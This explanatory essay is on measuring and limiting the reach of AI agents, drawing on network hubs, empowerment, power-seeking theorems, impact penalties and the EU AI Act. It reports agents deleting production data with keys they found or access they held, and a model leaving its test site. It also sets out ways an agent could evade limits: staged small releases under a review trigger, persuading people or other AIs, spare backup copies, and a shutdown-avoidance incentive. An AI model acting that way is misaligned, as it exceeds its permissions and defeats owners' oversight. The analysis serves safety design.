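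AWS restored the address in under three hours. But its system for managing servers depended on the database and had lost track of many of them. When the database came back, that system tried to re-register so many servers that its attempts timed out. New servers then started without working network connections, which caused failures in the service that distributes traffic among servers. Most of the remaining problems ended nearly 12 hours after the address was back. Some customers in other parts of the world also temporarily lost a function because their software relied on a service in Northern Virginia.

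The speed of such failures depends on what is spreading. Najem, Klushin and Touma (2025), in *Networked Infectiousness*, simulated an epidemic across about 1,550 localities in Lebanon. Infections peaked first in the hubs and took about 550 days to peak in the most remote places. The hubs peaked early partly because the simulation placed the first infections according to each locality's prominence in the traffic network. Still, an epidemic leaves months to protect remote places, far longer than the minutes the CrowdStrike update left.

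### Incidents with AI agents

AI agents have caused damage with single actions too, though the best-known recent cases each hit one organisation. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task for a start-up called PocketOS when it found a key in the code, which it used to reach and delete the live database.

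In October 2026, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a full season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

If Smith's order of events is right, the PocketOS agent first moved to a hub and then acted through it. A limit triggered only by the deletion would have had nine seconds to work, while one triggered by the agent's use of the key could have acted earlier.

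### Bottleneck states

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long looked for hubs in a different kind of network, where each node is a state of the world and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. A hub in this network is called a *bottleneck state*. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview, gives the example of an agent in one of two rooms whose goal is in the other. The doorway is a bottleneck, and so is holding the key if the door is locked, because each lets the agent reach a new region of states.

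The doorway connects the two rooms as the relay connects the two offices. If each room has 25 squares, there are 625 pairs with one square in each room, and every path between the squares in a pair crosses the doorway.

This research was originally meant to help agents learn faster by making the doorway a goal in its own right. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Şimşek and Barto's method, which chooses a state as a subgoal if its betweenness is much higher than that of every state within a set number of steps. In *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the peaks of betweenness include the passages between rooms and, in a taxi game, the moment of picking up the passenger. Someone trying to limit an agent could use the same method to list the states the agent should not enter without permission.

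Such a list would contain some false alarms. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses closeness to find bottlenecks, and some of the states flagged in its tests were away from the routes agents mostly take. *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) points out that these methods can also flag states where a mistake hardly matters because the agent can retrace its steps.

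An agent can undo entering a room by walking back out, but it may not be able to undo access to information the same way. After closing a password file, for example, it may still have the password.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent could influence what it later observes. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings:

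E = max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the mutual information, in bits, between the actions A and the later readings S′. The maximum is taken over every way the agent could choose its actions. If actions have no random effects, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent could produce. An agent that can open any one of four web pages has 2 bits of empowerment. If logging in lets it open any one of 1,024, it has 10 bits.

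Because the measure takes the maximum over choices of actions, access counts in full even if the agent never uses it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that the maximising choice is used to score a state, not to predict behaviour. This suits the password, which matters because of what the agent could do with it.

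Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* whether a related measure could detect a login. They removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration website, so an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. The benchmark gave no reward for logging in. GPT-4o, an older model, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step.

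Song and colleagues estimated how much information each action gave about the states that followed. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True values can't be negative, but the estimates are approximate. Most of the difference came from the password. The difference for usernames was not statistically significant, perhaps because a correct username gives no access without the password.

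Unlike the maximum, this version measures influence under the agent's actual behaviour. If an agent obtained a password but left it unused for a month, its score might hardly change. The score can also rise for unimportant reasons. In a test of customer service for a shop, smaller models scored higher because they made many kinds of invalid request and received many different error messages.

The model Qwen got a surprisingly high score on the measure for tasks set on a copy of Reddit, because in 40% of its runs it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as another error, one that inflated the measure, since leaving the site didn't help with the task. But for someone trying to keep an agent inside a boundary, that score would be the most useful one in the experiment.

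Like relative reachability, empowerment doesn't measure the importance of what the agent can reach. The ability to choose among 1,024 fonts adds 10 bits, while the ability to choose whether to delete a patient database adds one.

### Why many goals favour keeping options open

This might not matter much if agents rarely moved to hubs, but *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason to expect that they often would. It defines the power of a state as the best score an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible goals, and examines how often it is best for the agent to move towards states with more options.

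Suppose an agent must choose between two paths. The left path leads to one final state, where the agent must stay forever, and the right path leads to a choice of three such states. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the highest reward on the right. Going right is therefore best for three-quarters of these goals, even though none of them is defined in terms of power or options. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the expected best reward is 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right.

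The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes instead of counting final states. If one set includes a relabelled copy of the other, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning them favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Being shut down is usually a single final state, while staying on leaves many outcomes open, so most goals favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads only to the "game over" screen, and most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best to stay alive.

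More power is not always better for the agent's goal. In one example, an action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the alternative, but has only a one-third probability of being the best choice because it is a detour for most goals.

The proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe it completely, and that the agent always makes the best possible choice. The result on shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about long-run average reward. "Most goals" means most ways of reassigning rewards to states, but designers do not pick rewards at random.

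### The objection that trained agents are not optimal

The main objection is that nobody trains perfectly optimal agents. Training produces a system with habits that earned reward in the past, and these may not include seeking access that would help according to the theorem. Turner and colleagues accept that learned behaviour is rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that very capable AI systems will seek power. But they expect the main conclusions to generalise, partly because researchers are trying to make agents behave more optimally.

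Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the analysis to agents whose scores are within a margin ε (epsilon) of the best possible. Such an agent can lose at most ε of the power a state offers, measured on the same scale. If one state offers 0.25 more power than another and ε is 0.05, the first still gives this agent at least 0.20 more. The result is therefore less fragile, but the agent must still be nearly optimal for every goal considered, which is a demanding requirement for a trained system.

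The objection weakens any prediction that AI agents will generally seek power, but it matters less for measuring impact. GPT-4o looked for the login details because its task required them, and the PocketOS agent reportedly found its key during routine work. Neither case shows a general preference for power, but both agents gained access, and a good measure should count that whatever the cause.

### Both kinds of action at the clinic

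Suppose the password belongs to an account at a hosting company that runs the booking systems of 400 other clinics, with 2 million patients in total. The file is on a server inside the clinic. The hosting account is one step from the booking software, the other clinics' systems are two steps away, and their patients are three steps away. As in the earlier example, each person counts as 1, halved for each step.

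| Limit | Publishing a library update | Reading the password |
|---|---|---|
| Ten kilometres | Permitted if the library's files are on a nearby server | Permitted |
| Two steps | Permitted | Permitted |
| Weighted reach, counting effects only | 1,262,750 | 0 |
| Weighted reach, also counting gains in access | 1,262,750 | 250,000 |

The ten-kilometre limit fails because the hub can be next door or in the same building. Counting steps fails for the same reason, and it would also let the agent use the account to change the other clinics' systems, which are only two steps away. Effective distance could mislead in the opposite direction by making a hub's neighbours seem far away.

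Weighted reach gives the library update a high score. It gives the password nothing unless the designers also count

gain = max(A_after − A_before, 0)

where A is the weighted total of everything the agent could affect with the access it has. The password adds 2 million patients at a weight of 0.125 each, or 250,000. This is about 20 times the reach of changing a booking rule. A penalty on lost options alone would miss the gain, as it did when agents in the off-switch experiment disabled the switch.

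But the agent had permission to open the file all along, so if A counts every route that exists, the hosting account was already within reach and reading the password adds almost nothing. Turner and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that has an enormous number of possible actions, only two of which lead to certain valuable states. The agent can reach those states in principle, but it will almost certainly never discover how. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the best plans the agent knows about. Power in this sense increases as the agent learns.

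With that version, finding the password counts as a gain. The version that counts every route is useful to the clinic's owner, who could map the agent's possible routes before switching it on, notice the password and delete it. Designers would also have to count access the agent gives to others, to close the second-agent loophole Armstrong identified.

### Valuable actions that are also hub-like

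Publishing a mathematical proof takes one upload, and thousands of people may build on the result. Designing a vaccine or reporting a security flaw can have a similar reach. A strict limit on hub-like actions would seem to forbid some of the most useful things an AI could do.

Part of the answer is that readers can check a proof before they use it, while the computers that received CrowdStrike's update loaded it without anyone deciding they should. In the formula for weighted reach, this difference belongs in f, the share of an effect that survives each step. Suppose a mistaken proof has 100,000 readers and 1% of them miss the error. Its reach is 1,000, while a faulty update that installs itself on 100,000 people's computers has a reach of 100,000. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release these updates in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them, which adds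 a similar check.

This defence works better for mistakes than for large effects in general. A correct proof passes every check, so its reach may be the full 100,000, and its penalty would be larger than the mistaken proof's. No version of weighted reach can fix this, because it measures how large an effect is, not whether it is good. The agent could instead give the proof to its user, who would decide whether to publish it. If the user asked for a publishable proof, its readership is part of the task, though what readers later do with it may not be. Leaving the decision to the user would delay most proofs only briefly.

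People's decisions are a weaker safeguard when made in a hurry. In November 2026, outages hit US banks, airlines, Microsoft's email service and a classified network at the National Security Agency. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that Wall Street and agency sources had blamed updates meant to protect against AI-assisted attacks. A congressional official said that AI models were finding serious flaws so quickly that organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also links some of the failures to patches for flaws that AI had found. According to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026), the outages were probably not connected.

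If these accounts are right, finding the flaws was valuable but also contributed to widespread disruption, because people chose to install every patch. Keeping the flaws secret forever would have left the systems open to attack. An agent that finds a flaw could report it privately to the software's maintainers, so that far fewer people know about it at first and the maintainers have time to test a repair.

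## From a measure to an enforceable limit

A library update has a weighted reach of 1,262,750, but someone still has to turn that measure into a rule for whether the clinic's agent may publish it. The clinic's owner could confine the agent to a zone, give it a budget for total reach, or set a *trigger*, a level of reach above which the agent must ask a person before it acts.

### The clinic under three rules

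Suppose the owner is considering the following rules. Reach is calculated as before, with each person counting as 1, halved for each step they are from the booking software.

- a zone, in which the agent may affect only people within one step of the booking software
- a budget of 100,000 a month for the total reach of everything the agent does
- a trigger that makes the agent ask the owner before any action with a reach above 10,000

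| Action | Reach | Zone | Budget | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing referrals to the hospital | 12,500 | Forbidden | Permitted | Owner decides |
| Fixing a fault in the code library | 1,262,750 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Owner decides |
| Cancelling all the clinic's appointments | 250 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Erasing one medical record | 0.5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

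The zone forbids both repairs but allows the agent to cancel all of the clinic's appointments. Its advantage is that the owner can enforce it from outside by removing the agent's access. If the agent has no way to edit the library, it cannot break the limit, even if it predicts the effects of an edit badly.

The budget permits the referral repair eight times a month and blocks a ninth, even if patients are waiting for it. It also blocks the library fix, however useful. But the agent could cancel all the clinic's appointments 400 times before the budget ran out.

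A budget also needs a way to count effects that may not happen. Suppose a library edit has one chance in 1,000 of breaking every program that uses the library, and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected reach is about 1,263, so the agent could make 79 such edits a month, with a 7.6% chance of at least one disaster. If the budget counted the worst case instead, it would forbid even one such edit. And if the penalty for larger disasters grew faster than their probability shrank, the agent would put all its effort into making very unlikely disasters slightly less likely.

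The trigger puts into practice Yudkowsky's suggestion that a measure could rank a plan's effects for people to review. The owner can approve a good library fix and reject a bad one, which neither of the other rules allows. But review causes delays and takes people's attention. Suppose ten reviewers can each make 4 careful checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a total of 440 items. A catastrophic action ranked 1,000th on the day's list would go ahead unseen, unless the agent had to wait for an answer on every item.

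Asking people to review effects more often can make their reviews worse. In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. Operators could shorten the list of effects to review by approving some in advance. If the task is to cure cancer, for example, they could approve people noticing that they feel healthier. But an agent that scores better when people approve more effects has an incentive to persuade them to approve more.

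### Who estimates the reach

The budget and the trigger both depend on someone predicting an action's reach. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI calculates R with its own probability estimates. They ask what would happen if the AI changed the part of itself that makes those estimates. An AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to have low impact too, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't find this argument fully reassuring. If the designers had carelessly defined the estimates as whatever comes out of a certain box, for instance, the AI could alter the box.

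The clinic's owner could have a separate program estimate reach from a map of which systems depend on which. The agent could not lower its score by deceiving itself, but the program would have less information about the agent's plans. For example, it might detect an edit to one file but not the plan the edit was part of.

### Small actions that add up

A limit on the reach of each action does not limit their total reach. The agent could release its library update to 25,000 users at a time. Each of the 200 releases would have a reach of 6,250, so none would set off the trigger, although together they would go to all five million users. CrowdStrike promised staged releases as a safeguard after its outage, but here they would let the agent finish the update without ever having to ask the owner.

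A running total, like the one in the monthly budget, is the obvious remedy, but it can also count too much. If the agent changes a booking rule 100 times overnight while nobody is using the system, the total reaches 1,275,000, even though only the last version affects any patients.

Even a correct total for each agent leaves out effects that add up across agents. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how a biased chatbot could have such effects, for example by tending to argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it.

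Suppose, for illustration, that each conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing a person's mind, and 50 million people have one conversation each. About 5,000 people would then change their minds. No sensible limit would stop any single conversation, and nobody could predict which ones would matter, but the total is easy to predict. Random errors in different conversations partly cancel out, whereas a bias shared by every copy of the model pushes in one direction. Only someone who can see how all the copies are used, such as the company that provides the model, can add up the effects.

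### Effects that pass through someone else

An agent can also get around a limit on its own actions by getting someone else to act. If the clinic's agent persuades a programmer to publish a faulty edit, the log of the agent's changes shows only an email. Delegating to another AI has the same effect. OpenAI's 2025 edition requires an assistant that delegates work to ensure that whoever takes it on stays within the same limits and obeys later orders to stop. The requirement also covers people and companies, which an agent has far less control over than other AIs.

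It is hard to decide how much of what people do in response to an AI should count toward its impact. If all of it counts, the AI has a reason to withhold useful advice. If none of it counts, as when designers exempt the AI's message from the penalty, the AI faces no penalty for anything it persuades people to do.

As a compromise, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting one named result instead of the whole message. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process makes the choice if the AI is off. If the chosen stock beats all the others, the owners announce this. R then compares only worlds with that announcement, one where the AI chose the stock and one where the random process got lucky.

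The owners' profit appears in both worlds, so it adds nothing to R. If the AI took over the stock exchange to make its choice win, R would rise, because the takeover would not appear in the world with the lucky guess. This method works best for results that could plausibly have happened without the AI. The random process has one chance in 1,000 of picking the best stock, but it would almost never write a working cancer treatment.

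### The backup problem

Armstrong noticed that an impact penalty can disappear when a second AI is ready to do the same work. Suppose two AIs share a task, and each would do all of it if the other stopped. Each AI calculates its impact by comparing the actual world with one in which it does nothing. In that world the other AI does the work, so the result is nearly the same and the calculated impact is almost zero. Together they could break the software of five million people without either receiving a noticeable penalty.

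An agent might create this situation itself by building a spare copy during one task. The copy adds no impact as long as the two together do only what the agent would have done alone. When the next task begins, each has the other as a backup, so the penalty restrains neither.

Designers could make the agent consider later tasks when it decides whether to build the copy. But an agent that minimises its impact over many tasks may prepare for them in other ways. It might take control of the weather now so that its later actions disturb the weather less, or influence its programmers to give it lower-impact tasks.

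### Two AIs and an asteroid

People sometimes want an AI to have a large effect. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an asteroid heading for Earth and a laser that could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, because saving the Earth is an enormous impact. They therefore divide the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob supplies the y-coordinate, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is off.

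If Bob is off, the laser will almost certainly miss because it won't have the correct y-coordinate, so Alice can give the correct x-coordinate without much impact. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate. In fact both are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

This example, with invented numbers, shows why each AI helps. Suppose each coordinate has 1,000 possible values, and a random number replaces the answer of any AI that is off. Let R be the change in the probability of deflecting the asteroid, and let μ be 10. A single AI that gave both coordinates would raise the probability from almost 0 to 1, for a penalty of about 10. If its task score cannot exceed 1, the AI does nothing. Alice, assuming that Bob is off, raises the probability only to 0.001. Her penalty is about 0.01, so she answers correctly.

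The arrangement is useful because it permits one large effect that people have chosen while still giving each AI a reason to avoid others. If Alice escaped and took over the world, the impact would be large whether or not Bob was on, so the penalty would still deter her.

But Alice ignores everything that happens only when Bob is on, and Bob is almost certainly on. In the same way, two AIs could each supply half of a dangerous computer program, with each half harmless alone. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a condition under which nothing happens if the other AI is off, but a nuclear war starts if it is on. This counts as low impact if only the first case is considered. They found no easy way to exclude such artificial conditions while keeping the ones they want.

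The asteroid creates another loophole. Alice expects it to hit, so she may disregard any harm that would come later. For example, she could start a fraud to pay for more computers if none of the victims would ask for their money back before the impact.

The arrangement is also fragile. If Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that engineers will find the y-coordinate without Bob, her penalty rises to about 5 and she refuses to help. If Alice and Bob are robots that can see each other working, each has to explain away the evidence that the other is on, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined. AI agents that share files and messages would meet such evidence all the time.

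The backup problem and the asteroid example are mirror images. This table shows what each AI calculates as its own impact when the two AIs have a joint effect of size 1.

| Situation | If each assumes the other is off | If each assumes the other is on | Effect of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: either AI can do the job alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asteroid: the job needs both AIs | About 0 | 1 | 1 |

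To stop several low-impact AIs from having a large impact together, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. Each AI then acts as if the others were off, which solves the backup problem but allows joint effects like the one on the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein describe this as a patch for one particular problem.

Comparing the actual world with one in which both AIs are off gives 1 in both situations. This baseline requires knowing which AIs belong together, which is difficult when different companies run them. It would also count the asteroid's deflection in full, so people would have to exempt that result by name.

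### Reach in the EU AI Act

Some laws already use reach. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose *systemic risk*. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has "a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach". The impact may instead come from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In either case, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

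Annex XIII of the Act lists criteria for deciding whether a model belongs in this category. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once a company has offered the model to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". Another is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no threshold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the definition and these criteria unchanged.

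A company may exceed the 10,000 figure and keep selling the model. Once it does, the Commission must consider the model's reach when deciding whether the extra duties apply.

In network terms, the rule counts businesses one step from the provider and gives each the same weight, regardless of how many customers it has or what it uses the model for. A bank with 20 million customers counts the same as a shop with 20.

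Röttger and colleagues propose counting people instead. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, and would have providers report monthly how many users sent more than a set number of requests. They exclude anyone affected indirectly, such as someone who reads an article without knowing that an AI wrote it. They argue that including these people would make reach "effectively infinite", since it would cover every internet user. This argument has the same form as the light-cone objection to counting effects.

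The one-step cut-off suits chatbots, which mainly affect the people who talk to them, but it works badly for agents. The clinic's owner may be the only person who gives the agent instructions, so the agent counts as adding one user to the model's reach, even though its edits to the code library could affect five million people.

The direct count can miss people even with chatbots. A company may pay for access to a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection between programs, and build a service on it for a million customers, but the model's provider sees only one user. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require that company to report its users too, and they accept that some people would be counted twice.

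They also leave out models used in critical settings such as hospitals and power grids, which they call an alternative conception of reach. They argue that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. That is reasonable for the risk they have in mind, the slow spread of a bias, but less convincing for an agent with access to a hub, where one mistake can spread before anyone reacts.

### What AI developers ask of their models

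The 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires a model and its user to have a shared understanding, called the *scope of autonomy*, of what the model may do unsupervised. The scope includes a zone of allowed tools, a budget for cost, and a trigger that determines when the model must stop and ask. Every scope must also include a time after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

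Within that scope, the model should cause as little disruption as it can to users and to everyone else. It should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, ideally without the user's help. This preference resembles the reachability penalties and has the same weakness, because reversing an action may not undo the harm it has already done. OpenAI also asks models to reduce such risks by making backups and doing trial runs before irreversible steps.

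The same edition lists gaining wider permissions as a side effect, and forbids a model from acquiring resources or creating more agents without authorisation. These rules would cover the clinic's agent if it used the hosting company's password, even before it changed anything for a patient. The scope includes no count of the people an action could affect. OpenAI addresses the widest harms separately, with absolute bans on uses such as building weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance.

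OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the new edition with the previous one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

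A rule about foreseeable consequences defines nearness by prediction, much as Armstrong and Levinstein do in the example of the voter's breakfast. Even a distant harm counts if the model can predict it. The rule therefore misses any effects the model fails to predict, including most of those outside the systems it has information about.

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for its Claude models, and its summary of that document describes two ways of avoiding harm. In most cases Claude should weigh the values at stake, which leaves the model to judge how much worse a widespread harm is than a contained one. A few *hard constraints* apply whatever the circumstances, such as never giving significant help to an attack with biological weapons. That constraint rules out a kind of act that could do very widespread harm, whether its effects would be near or far. The hard constraints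 don't cover kinds of widespread harm that nobody listed, such as the damage from a faulty update to a popular code library, so preventing those depends on the model's judgement.

Both companies train their models to follow these documents, but the training is imperfect. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals, and OpenAI said in the 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* that its models did not yet fully reflect it. The clinic's owner can still withdraw the agent's permission to edit the library, which works whether or not the model follows its instructions.
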